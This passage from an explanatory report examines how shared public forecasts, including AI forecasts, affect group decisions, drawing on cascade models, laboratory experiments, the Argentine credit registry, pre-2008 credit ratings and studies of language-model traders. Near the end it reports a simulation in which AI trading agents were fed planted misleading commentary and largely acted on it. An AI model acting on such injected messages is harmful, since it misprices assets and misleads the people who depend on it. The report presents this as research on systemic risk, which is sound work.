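The group eventually settles on the wrong choice with probability (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. A government acting alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the group gains little from all its evidence. If 11 governments pooled their evidence and took a majority vote, they would be wrong 12% of the time, and 101 governments would be wrong less than once in a thousand. If governments simply followed their own evidence when the odds were even, instead of tossing a coin, the group's error rate would fall from 29% to 20%.

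### How a forecast can start or break a cascade

If a forecaster publishes a forecast before any government decides, and the forecast is more accurate than a single government's evidence, the cascade starts immediately. Even the first government follows the forecast against its own evidence, so no government's decision reveals its evidence. The group is then exactly as accurate as the forecast. If the forecast is weaker, the first government can follow its own evidence, and the others can learn from that evidence.

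| How often the forecast is right | How often the group settles on the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 29% |
| 60% | 26% |
| 65% | 24% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% |

Governments as a group do worse with a forecast that is right 70% of the time than with no forecast, even though it is more accurate than any single government's evidence. They also do worse with it than with a forecast that is right only 65% of the time. Svensson's result that a forecast at least as good as private evidence is always better than none therefore doesn't apply to governments that learn from each other's decisions. But the harmful range is narrow. Any forecast that is right more than 71% of the time is better than none, and a very accurate one is far better.

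Cascades can also break easily. In the example without a forecast, the odds stay at 5 to 2 even after a hundred governments have made the same choice, because only the first two decisions contained any information. If someone then publishes a report that points the other way and is right just 60% of the time, the odds fall to 5 to 3, which is low enough for a government with contrary evidence to act on that evidence. Governments' choices then start to reveal their private evidence again, which gives the group another chance to find the right answer.

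A cascade is harder to break when the forecast that starts it is more accurate. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, a contrary report must be right more than two thirds of the time to restart learning. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to 82%.

These figures assume that everyone knows where the agreement came from. If each government had privately asked the same chatbot and mistaken the others' decisions for independent evidence, ten matching decisions would seem to favour the group's choice by odds of about 1,000 to 1. A government would then need a report with exceptionally strong contrary evidence to change its mind.

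Choosing a level from 0 to 100 reveals more than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an observer knows that the forecast is 40 and that a government gives it four fifths of the weight and its own evidence one fifth. If the government chooses exactly 44, the observer can work out that the government's evidence pointed to 60. But if the observer knows the choice only to the nearest ten, that evidence could have pointed anywhere from 15 to 65.

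People can also reveal what they know by publishing it. In theory, silence should look suspicious, because anyone with good news would share it. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) shows that a favourable public signal can weaken this pressure to disclose. If a published forecast suggests that an AI company's systems are safe, people may be less suspicious when the company withholds its test results, so it has less reason to release them. In the paper's model, which a laboratory experiment supported, the public can end up knowing less than it would without the signal. The loss is greatest when the signal is good enough to change people's beliefs but too noisy to replace the missing information.

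### A forecaster that learns from its own followers

Both problems get worse if the forecaster learns from what its users do. Suppose the right level of preparation is 60 but the forecast is 40. A large group of governments gives the forecast four fifths of the weight and their own evidence one fifth. The errors in their evidence cancel out, so they choose 44 on average. The next year, the forecaster uses 44 as the best available estimate and publishes it. The governments collect new evidence, which again centres on 60, and choose 47.2 on average.

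The forecast's error shrinks by a fifth each year, so halving it takes just over three years. If the governments also want to match each other and r is 3/4, they give the forecast 94% of the weight, and halving the error takes more than 11 years. If they have stopped gathering evidence altogether, they choose 40 every year and the forecaster never discovers the mistake. The forecast may seem very accurate even in the first case, because in the first year it is only 4 points away from what governments do, although it is 20 points away from what they should do.

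*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) studies a similar loop in a network where people learn from each other. An AI system combines people's current beliefs into a single signal, which they then use to update those beliefs. The AI helps if people eventually agree on an estimate closer to the best possible one than they would have reached without it.

In another simulation, people can learn for themselves, copy each other or copy an AI that follows the population's average. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Collins and co-authors, 2026) reports that the AI didn't remove Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off in the long run. People benefit from copying only while enough others are still learning for themselves. The paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after copying had failed.

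If the weight governments give a forecast is known, the forecaster can try to correct for its influence. Suppose the forecast was 40 and governments gave it four fifths of the weight. An average choice of 44 then implies that their own evidence averaged (44 − 0.8 × 40) / 0.2 = 60. But this calculation multiplies any error in measuring their choices by 5, or by about 17 if they gave the forecast 94% of the weight. If governments rely on the forecast completely, their choices reveal nothing about their own evidence.

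## How do people weigh public and private information in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people who want to match each other give a public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies, but usually less than theory predicts. Most reason only a step or two ahead about what others will do, which makes the harm in Morris and Shin's model less likely. However, people also misjudge how accurate signals are. When they trade with each other, prices can depend heavily on a public signal even though nobody earns anything by matching.

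### Two hints and a partner

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, turned the model into a game for pairs. A computer drew a number between 50 and 450, and each player received two hints, both within 10 of that number. One hint was private, and the other was public, so both partners saw it and knew that they both did. Each player then chose a number and lost points according to its squared distance from the true number and from the partner's choice. The 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg, changed partners at random every round.

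The instructions give an example with r at 1/4. The public hint is 420.1, the private hint is 410.0, and the player chooses 415.2. The true number is 419.4, and the partner chooses 413.7. The player earns 400 − 3 × 4.2² − 1.5² = 344.8 points.

Because the two hints are equally precise, someone who cares only about the true number should choose the midpoint between them. For players who also want to match each other, the formula from the second section gives the public hint an equilibrium weight of 1/(2 − r). The table shows what players did in the later rounds, using figures from the version of the experiment published in 2014, which added sessions at r = 3/4.

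| Coordination weight (r) | Weight players gave the public hint | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3/4 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 |

Players relied more on the public hint when matching mattered more, but the effect was smaller than the theory predicts. At r = 1/2, they gave the hint 56% of the weight, compared with 67% in equilibrium. They came no closer to equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds at r = 1/4 or 1/2.

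At r = 1, players earn points only for matching their partner, so they should ignore their private hints. Players still gave those hints about a quarter of the weight, which seems to have lowered their scores. Pairs that received only the public hint averaged 92 points out of a possible 100. Pairs with both hints averaged 77 if they played this game early in the session and 88 if they played it last, after practice with other versions.

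### How far ahead do people think?

Cornand and Heinemann explain these results with levels of reasoning. A level-1 player treats the public hint only as evidence about the true number and ignores what it reveals about the partner. A player at any higher level makes the best response to a partner one level below, and choices get closer to equilibrium as the level rises.

In the running example, a level-1 government chooses 44. A level-2 government expects the others to choose 40.8 on average, so with r at 3/4 it chooses

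(1/4) × 44 + (3/4) × 40.8 = 41.6

In equilibrium it would choose 41.2, because it would also expect the others to move towards the forecast in order to match each other.

Level-2 players would give the public hint a weight of 0.63 at r = 1/2 and 0.69 at r = 3/4. Players in the experiment gave it slightly less weight on average, 0.56 and 0.66, so they behaved as if they reasoned at level 2 or slightly below.

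Individual players differed widely from these averages. In the main sessions at r = 1/2, about a quarter of players gave the two hints roughly equal weight, and another quarter were between levels 1 and 2. About 18% gave the private hint more weight than the public one, and about 15% gave the public hint more than its equilibrium weight.

Players also underestimated how much the public hint revealed about their partners' beliefs. When asked to predict their partner's estimate of the true number, they should have put 75% of the weight on the public hint. Players who were asked early in the session put only 57% on it, while others who had already played the matching games put 72%. This mistake explains only part of the result. If it had been the only one, the players asked early would later have put about 59% of the weight on the public hint at r = 1/2, but they put 54%.

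### Why thinking less can protect a group

Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, worked out what level-2 reasoning would do in Morris and Shin's original model, where matching is a zero-sum contest. If everyone reasons at level 2, the mean squared miss is

1/(α + β) + r²αβ/(α + β)³

The first term is the miss that would remain if everyone weighted the forecast correctly, and the second is the additional miss from overweighting it. A more precise forecast reduces the first term. It can increase the second, but by at most r² times that reduction. Since r is below 1, a more precise forecast always reduces the total miss.

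The next table uses the same values as the one in the second section, with r = 3/4 and β = 1.

| Forecast's precision (α) | Mean squared miss with ideal weights | At level 2 | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

A level-2 government gives the forecast extra weight because the others have seen it, but doesn't expect them to do the same, so the overweighting doesn't compound. At level 3 it starts to compound, and a better forecast can again do harm, but only if r is above about 0.6 and private evidence is at least five times as precise as the forecast.

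People in real groups reason at different levels. Cornand and Heinemann simulated groups with the mix of behaviour they had observed, and a more precise forecast helped in every case. But this result depended largely on players whose choices fitted none of the levels, such as those who trusted their private hint more than the public one. Without these players, a more precise forecast could do harm when r was above 3/4 and private evidence was more than 20 times as precise as the forecast. So limited reasoning makes the original warning less likely to apply but doesn't rule it out.

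The result changes if matching benefits everyone, as in Woodford's version. People who reason at level 2 then rely too little on the forecast. Better private evidence can make the group worse off by making their choices differ more. This can happen when r is above about 0.6 and private evidence is less than three times as precise as the forecast. The five governments meet both conditions at r = 3/4, although the loss would be tiny.

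### Misjudging how good a signal is

The two hints were equally precise in the Strasbourg experiment, but Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014) varied the precision of the public hint in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*. Their 108 participants played in groups of six. Private hints were always within 10 of the true number, while the public hint was within 5, 10 or 20, and the players knew which. In each round, participants estimated the true number and then played the matching game.

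Each cell in the table shows the average weight players gave the public hint, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

| Public hint is within | Estimating the number | Matching game, r = 0.5 | Matching game, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 (0.91) | 0.75 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.98) |
| 10 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| 20 | 0.36 (0.09) | 0.48 (0.16) | 0.61 (0.39) |

Players trusted the accurate hint too little and the inaccurate one far too much, even when they had no reason to match anyone. When the hints were equally precise and r = 0.5, the players' weights were almost exactly at equilibrium, unlike those of the players in Strasbourg. The weights from any one experiment therefore warrant some caution.

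The inaccurate hint probably made people's choices less accurate. A player who relied only on a private hint would typically miss by 5.8. If everyone gave the inaccurate public hint the average weight of 0.48, they would typically miss by 6.3. In theory, a public signal can't reduce accuracy in this way at r = 0.5. (The group could still have gained overall, because in this game matching had real value.)

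The desire to match others can also correct the mistake of giving accurate public information too little weight. When the public hint was accurate, players gave it a weight of 0.72 in their estimates, although its accuracy justified 0.91. In the matching game at r = 0.85, they raised this to 0.86. Officials who distrust a very accurate AI forecast might likewise make better decisions because they expect other governments to use it.

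### When people trade instead of matching

The players in these games earned points for matching. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues studied traders who didn't, and a public signal still strongly affected prices.

In the market described in the first section, traders could buy private hints about an asset that would pay either 10 or nothing. They traded in groups of about 15, for three minutes at a time, and each started with 1,000 units of cash and ten assets. Private hints cost 4 units each and were right 80% of the time. Some groups received a free public signal, which was usually just as accurate but was right only 70% of the time in one version of the experiment.

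To judge the prices, the researchers calculated what the asset would be worth to someone who could see every hint in the market:

10 / [1 + (1/4)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of hints that point to a payment minus the number that point to no payment. A free signal that is right 80% of the time counts as one more hint. If n is 4, the asset is worth 9.96, while someone who has seen only one hint values it at either 8 or 2. A public signal should therefore matter very little once traders have collected several private hints and prices reflect them.

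| Free signal | Private hints traders bought | Accuracy of prices by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most | About 90% |
| Public, right 80% of the time | Fewer | About 70% |
| Public, right 70% of the time | Fewer still | About 80% |
| Common, right 80% of the time | Fewest | About 90% |

An accuracy of 90% means that prices were off by about 1 on average, out of a maximum payment of 10.

Crowding out can't explain the inaccurate prices. Traders bought the fewest hints when they had a common signal, yet prices were about as accurate as with no free signal. With the more accurate public signal, prices weren't fully accurate even when the signal was right, although the hints traders held would nearly always have revealed the payment.

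The public and common signals that were right 80% of the time differed only in whether traders knew that everyone had received the same signal. This strongly suggests that traders' beliefs about each other caused the distortion.

Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues suggest how this might work. Suppose a trader's private hints all point to a payment of 10, while the public signal points to no payment. She would profit by buying at almost any price below 10. But she expects many other traders to know only the public signal and to value the asset at 2, so she offers a price close to 2. The more traders do this, the less the price reflects their private information.

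The experiment didn't test each step of this explanation. It also had only two groups of traders for each version of the market, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

The market results are consistent with those from the matching games because limited reasoning has different effects in the two settings. In the matching games, each further step of reasoning moves people closer to the public signal, so people who stop early rely on it less. In the market, perfectly rational traders would either refuse to trade or arrive at prices that gave every hint its proper weight. Prices can overweight the public signal only because traders aren't perfectly rational. Limited reasoning therefore doesn't always protect a group from overweighting.

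Traders who bought no private hints earned above-average profits in every version of the market, so buying them was often a poor investment for the buyer.

The asset closely resembles a contract on a prediction market, where people trade on whether an event will happen. Even when the market price is close to a public AI forecast, traders might hold evidence against the forecast that the price doesn't reflect, so people may mistake the price for independent confirmation.

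### Do people follow other people's decisions?

In cascade experiments, by contrast, people decide one after another and often rely too much on their own information.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, asked participants to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. In the basic version, two thirds of the balls were light in one urn and dark in the other. Each participant privately saw one ball and then announced a guess to everyone. If the first guesses agree, later participants should follow them even if their own ball suggests the other urn. Such cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which they were possible.

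*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. When people would have done better to follow others against their own hint, they failed to do so more than half the time. On average, they abandoned their hint only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, when they should have done so at anything above even odds.

Weizsäcker's result may overstate the problem. In a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the hints from the data, although participants knew the true figures. Chance variation in the data could then make a sensible decision look like a mistake. They simulated players who followed others in 88% of the situations where doing so was the better choice, and Weizsäcker's method put the figure at only 61%.

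Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the true figures to analyse 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, compared with the 44% Weizsäcker reported. The odds at which they abandoned their own hint fell to about 1.6 to 1. When their own hint was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. People therefore still favoured their own information, but less than the first analysis suggested.

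This bias can help a group. In the cascade example from the last section, the third government's evidence conflicts with the first two decisions, but the odds that this evidence is wrong are only 5 to 4. A government that behaved like the average participant would follow its own evidence anyway, and later governments would learn from its decision. The third government would be slightly more likely to make a mistake, but the group would have a better chance of finding the right answer.

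People may trust other people's decisions less readily than a hint with a stated accuracy, because they have to judge how well the others reasoned. An AI forecast with a published record is more like the hint, but people might be as reluctant to trust a forecast from an unfamiliar system as they are to trust a stranger's guess.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates?

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and co-authors reported an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered questions about geography and crime. They worked in groups of 12 and estimated each answer five times. Between attempts, some saw the group's average, some saw every member's estimate, and some saw neither. Students who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group's overall answer didn't become more accurate. An outsider might therefore have taken their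 agreement as a sign that they were right.

In a 2017 study, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola recruited 1,360 people online and placed them in groups of 40. In some groups, each person saw the average estimate of four others. Estimates again became more similar, but this time the group's average also became more accurate. People whose first estimates were poor tended to revise them more, so the better estimates had more influence.

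In other groups, everyone could see one person's estimate. These groups tended to move towards it, which could make the average better or worse. A shared AI forecast is in a similar position because everyone can see it. It may be far more accurate than a randomly chosen person, but the group depends just as heavily on a single source.

In both studies, people's estimates became more similar when they could see each other's. Whether the group becomes more accurate depends on who influences whom, and on whether the people who know least are the most willing to change their minds.

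### How much can these experiments tell us about real decisions?

Players had very little money to gain by reasoning further, so it's hardly surprising that they didn't. In Strasbourg, they earned between €16 and €31 for about 90 minutes. At r = 1/2, they gave the public hint an average weight of 0.56, but the best response to a partner who did the same was about 0.64. Switching to 0.64 would have earned a player about a fifth of a cent more per round, or six cents over 30 rounds.

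A government with much more at stake might think further ahead and so rely more heavily on a public forecast. But higher stakes wouldn't necessarily remove every mistake. In Cornand and Baeriswyl's experiment, players lost more by misjudging the inaccurate public hint than by misjudging the accurate one, yet they misjudged the inaccurate one by more.

Participants' experience also matters, and most were students with little practice. In Strasbourg, players who had practised pure matching with both hints gave the public hint a weight of 0.59 in the early rounds at r = 1/2, compared with 0.52 for those who had practised it with only one hint. Diplomats and financial regulators coordinate with their counterparts as part of their job, so they might rely on public forecasts more than students do, but they may also know more about when to distrust those forecasts.

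The artificial hints are probably the most serious limitation. Participants knew exactly how accurate each hint was, and the errors in different hints were unrelated. Officials rarely know how accurate an AI forecast is on a given question, and their own evidence may contain the same mistakes as the forecast. They may also have good reasons to trust a particular source, whereas one participant's private hint was no better than another's.

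The exact weights are therefore a poor guide to how much a ministry would rely on a forecast, but comparisons within each experiment are more useful. For example, the public and common signals in the asset market differed only in what traders knew about each other, so neither the low stakes nor the use of students can explain why prices were so much worse with the public signal.

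## What has happened when central banks and financial firms relied on shared assessments?

Central banks and financial firms have relied on shared assessments for decades, with mixed results. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were once clearly better than private ones, and central bank guidance tends to bring private forecasts closer together. But banks in Argentina cut their lending when they learned that other lenders would soon see their assessments, and before 2008 investors relied on credit ratings that were wrong about thousands of securities at once. Most of the evidence on AI forecasts so far comes from simulations.

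### How good were the Federal Reserve's forecasts?

In the original model, a public forecast does harm only if it is much less accurate than private evidence. Christina and David Romer's *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000) lets us check this for the United States by comparing the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared before policy meetings with those of commercial forecasters, using data up to 1991. The Federal Reserve's errors were smaller, as Cornand and Heinemann note. The gap was so wide that someone with both forecasts should have given the commercial one almost no weight.

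If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, even a much noisier private forecast would have received some weight, like the one fifth in the running example. A weight near zero implies that commercial forecasters knew very little that the Federal Reserve didn't know.

The Federal Reserve's advantage most likely came from its greater spending on data and analysis, as Svensson suggested. The Federal Reserve also knows its own plans for interest rates, but rate changes take a year or more to affect inflation, so this knowledge can't explain much of its advantage in forecasting shorter periods. The advantage later shrank. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that between 1992 and 2001 it remained only for inflation, and only over very short horizons.

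However, the Federal Reserve keeps these forecasts confidential for about five years, so the comparison shows how precise a public forecast could have been, but not what would have happened if everyone had received it. Private forecasters saw only the resulting changes in interest rates, and Romer and Romer found that the forecasters revised their own inflation forecasts in response.

### Does guidance make private forecasts better or only more alike?

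Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007), in *Social Value of Public Information: Testing the Limits to Transparency*, tested three predictions from Morris and Shin's model by studying how markets responded to statements by members of the committee that sets US interest rates. According to Cornand and Heinemann's summary, Ehrmann and Fratzscher argue that imprecise public information made the committee's next decisions harder to predict. This fits the theory, but members may also speak less precisely when the committee is undecided, and its decisions would be hard to predict then anyway.

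In *Purdah* (2009), the same two economists measured how strongly markets reacted when committee members broke the rule against commenting publicly shortly before a meeting. Short-term interest rates reacted three to four times as strongly to these comments as to comments made at other times. The comments also made markets more volatile, whereas those made at other times tended to calm them. Traders may have overreacted, or they may have reasonably assumed that anyone who spoke so close to a decision was revealing something important.

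Cross-country studies mostly measure disagreement among private forecasters. *The Role of Central Bank Transparency for Guiding Private Sector Forecasts* (Ehrmann, Eijffinger and Fratzscher, 2012) found that forecasters in 12 advanced economies disagreed less when their central bank was more open. *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?* (Jain and Sutherland, 2020) used data from 23 countries and found that the effect was mostly on forecasts of upcoming interest rate decisions, and weaker for forecasts of the wider economy. Agreement about interest rates is less worrying than it sounds, because the central bank sets them and its guidance is partly a statement of its own intentions.

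Less disagreement among forecasters doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, since a shared forecast brings their predictions closer together even when it is badly wrong. The effect of openness is also hard to isolate, because many central banks became more open while inflation in their countries was becoming more stable, which would make forecasters agree more anyway.

*Can More Public Information Raise Uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence of a drawback. It examines forward guidance, in which a central bank announces what it expects to do with interest rates. Across several countries, guidance generally made bond yields less sensitive to economic news. But guidance that extended only to a date in the near future made yields more sensitive, as if investors had become less certain.

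Their explanation is that investors also learn from market prices, which reveal less of what other investors know when the public signal improves. This loss can outweigh the gain from a slightly better signal, but a much better signal reduces uncertainty. The effect resembles the crowding out of information in the models in the fifth section. However, central banks also choose their guidance to suit the circumstances, and those that committed only for a short period may have done so because the outlook was unusually uncertain.

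### Lenders who reacted before they learned anything

A change to Argentina's credit registry in 1998 came much closer to an experiment. Every bank had to report each month how much each borrower owed and how risky the borrower was, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Banks could see each other's reports on a borrower only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 in total or had a rating of 3 or worse. In April 1998 the central bank announced that it would switch from magnetic tapes to CD-ROMs, which made it cheap to share reports on nearly everyone. The change affected 540,000 firms and individuals. It applied to reports from January onwards, including those that banks had written before the announcement, when they didn't expect other lenders to see them.

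*Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) compared two groups of firms with ratings of 1 or 2. Firms in the first group owed between $175,000 and $200,000, and other lenders would soon be able to see their records. Firms in the second group owed between $200,000 and $225,000, so their records were already visible. The table shows how debt changed in the first group relative to the second.

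| Debt measured | Change relative to similar firms |
|---|---|
| All firms | 8% to 12% lower within a year |
| Firms with a perfect record | 9% to 11% lower after a year |
| Firms with at least one rating of 2 | 19% to 25% lower within five months |
| Debt owed to the bank that gave the 2 | 30% to 40% lower within five months |
| Firms with several lenders | 10% to 17% lower after nine to twelve months |
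| Firms with one lender | No significant change |

The fourth row is the best evidence that publicity itself mattered. A bank that had rated a firm 2 already knew its own bad news about the firm, yet its lending to the firm fell by 15% in the month after the announcement, when other banks' reports were still mostly unavailable. Its lending fell even when all the firm's other lenders had rated the firm 1, which meant the bank was about to receive good news.

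A bank with doubts about a firm may keep lending if it expects other banks to do the same. If those banks are about to learn of its doubts, it expects them to hold back, which could leave the firm short of cash, so it holds back first. The effect came from banks withholding new loans, and Hertzberg and colleagues found no sign that banks called in existing loans more often. Among firms rated 2, the chance of default in the month after the announcement rose by 13 percentage points.

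Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Crowding out might have reduced lending, with banks putting less effort into checking borrowers once they could rely on each other's reports, but lending to firms with only one lender should then have fallen too. The registry might have revealed debts that firms had been hiding, but lending fell before most of the information arrived, and firms that turned out to have no other lenders should have gained. Repeating the analysis with a false announcement date and with a false threshold of $300,000 showed no effect in either case.

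The timing is imperfect, because the first CD-ROM came out on May 20 with about 27% of the January entries, so banks may have learned a little in the first month. The estimates also cover only firms close to the $200,000 threshold. Some of the money these firms lost may have gone to better borrowers. Other studies have found that countries with credit registries tend to have more lending overall, but that comparison doesn't show that registries are the cause.

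Even so, the study shows that sharing assessments can do harm without anyone making a mistake, such as overweighting a poor forecast. In the published version, Liberti, Herzberg and Paravisini (2011) conclude that lenders cut credit "while learning nothing new about the firm." A public AI assessment of a struggling company could have the same effect even if it were accurate and only repeated what each lender already suspected.

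### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, investors around the world relied on a few agencies to rate securities built from American home loans, and many of these shared ratings were wrong. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the US government's commission on the crisis, found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

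Part of the problem was how the agencies produced the ratings. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of other debts. They found that a leading agency often gave its triple-A rating to a larger share of a CDO than its main model supported. The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments from the model's result later suffered the worst downgrades. The companies that issued the CDOs also paid for the ratings, which gave agencies a reason to be generous.

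It is less clear whether investors stopped doing their own research because they had the ratings. In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, Adelino (2009) tested whether the yields that investors first demanded on mortgage securities predicted later downgrades, after accounting for the rating. They did for securities rated below triple-A, so those investors had information that the ratings didn't contain. Yields on triple-A securities did not predict later downgrades.

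We would expect this if top ratings crowded out private research. But people often buy triple-A securities because they want something safe that needs no research, and they might have known just as little without the ratings. Investors also had reasons to buy that didn't depend on their beliefs, since regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities and many funds could buy only securities with good ratings. Similar portfolios therefore don't show that investors ignored their own evidence.

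Many of them may not have had any evidence against the ratings. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases and sales of managers who worked with mortgage securities. On average, these managers didn't sell before the crash or become more cautious. They seem to have shared the belief that house prices were safe, and the agencies' models made similar assumptions. This is closer to the conventional wisdom in Morris, Shin and Tong's example, where the forecast repeats a mistake its users already make, than to people ignoring good private information.

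The case therefore shows that a few widely trusted sources made the same large mistake and that much of the financial system depended on them. The idea that investors would have avoided the losses without published ratings is conjecture.

### What central banks know about shared AI

Several financial authorities have warned that AI could create a similar dependence. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), suggested that widespread adoption could increase herding and make markets move together. The ECB returned to the subject on November 18, 2026, in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026).

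EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports survey figures on AI use. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. In American surveys, use was higher in finance, technology and professional services than in manufacturing. The study also cites the AI company Anthropic, which classed 39% of task-oriented conversations on its Claude website as automation in August 2025, up from 27% in January.

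The study warns that financial firms that depend on the same few AI companies could face shared risks even if they use AI for different tasks. But the adoption figures don't show whether firms that use the same provider also make similar decisions. To find out, researchers would need to compare the firms' trades or loans, ideally before and after they started using the same system.

Banks can share a provider without sharing a forecast. If one bank uses a model to detect fraud and another uses it to choose investments, a failure at the provider could disrupt both, but neither would copy the other's view of the market. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) mentions heavy reliance on a small group of providers as an operational risk, alongside cyberattacks. Two banks could also use models from different providers and still receive nearly the same forecast.

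The question of whether shared models would lead to herding was still open in May 2026, when it was one of the topics for a panel at the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026).

### Do AI traders follow each other?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro) a trading task that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Participants took turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each participant could see earlier trades and had a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time. After each trade, the price changed to reflect what that trade seemed to reveal.

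The models herded less than the professionals. In the first version of the experiment, the models bought on a good private signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second, where the price moved more slowly, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models ignored their private signal and traded on the trading history in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

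But the models weren't simply better at weighing the evidence. In one case, earlier sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and an AI trader considered what to do with a bad signal. It reasoned that a bad signal left a 30% chance of a value of 100, so the asset was worth 30 and it should buy. However, if the price correctly reflected the earlier trades, the chance was only 15.52% before the signal and about 7% after it, so the trader should have sold.

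Nearly two thirds of the models' explanations made the same mistake: they calculated the asset's value from the private signal alone. This kept the models from following the crowd, but it also kept them from using the information in earlier trades. In the second version of the experiment, following earlier trades would have been the better choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models never did so. Even when Hansen and Lee told them when herding was the best choice, the models still tended not to herd.

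Another test revealed a weakness that models might share. When the researchers replaced the original white and blue signals with green for good news and red for bad, the models did about as well as before. When they swapped green and red, the models made very few rational decisions, although the instructions explained what each colour meant. A habit like this, learned from human writing, could lead many AI traders to make the same mistake without watching each other.

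Hansen and Lee say they didn't study what happens when many investors depend on the same model. Their traders had separate private signals, while investors who ask one AI system about a company may all receive the same answer. The models they tested are also old. Herding on good information can be sensible for each trader, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that sensible and foolish herding both increase the risk of very large losses.

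### What happens when AI traders share bad information?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked directly at similarity between models. The team, which includes the financial economist Andrew Lo, divides each AI trader's order into two parts. One is a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The other is everything else, such as a reaction to recent trends. If this second part has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, its average across N traders has variance

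(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term disappears as the number of traders grows, but the second remains. The forecast's error doesn't cancel out across the five governments for the same reason.

To estimate the second term, the researchers gave seven language models 64 invented market situations. The variance for a single model was 0.021. Averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, and by the formula, averaging five would already reduce it to about 0.012. Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests were more strongly correlated. Correlation did not differ significantly between pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies, so buying from several providers may give less protection than it seems to.

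The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. The second part of an order also isn't necessarily an error. The situations included analysts' opinions, and better models may respond to those opinions in similar ways because doing so is reasonable.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with a single asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were AI agents, all using the same model within a market, and the rest placed random orders. The AI agents saw a noisy estimate of the asset's true value. The more AI agents there were, the closer the price stayed to that value. When all the traders were AI agents, the gap between price and true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The gap was largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three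 models tested, because it traded most cautiously.

The result reversed when every AI trader read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of AI traders' orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

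The simulation shows how much damage a shared source can do, but not how much of that damage came from the models being alike. Any group of traders who believed the same false messages would misprice the asset, and the researchers didn't test people. They also didn't give different messages to different traders or mix several AI models in one market. The claim that better models create riskier markets rests mainly on the correlations in the first experiment, because the three models in the second are too few to show a trend.

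Mixing models wouldn't necessarily keep a market stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put 15 language models into simulated asset markets and found that mixed markets could become highly variable without any outside shock. Some agents made prices more volatile while raising their own profits.

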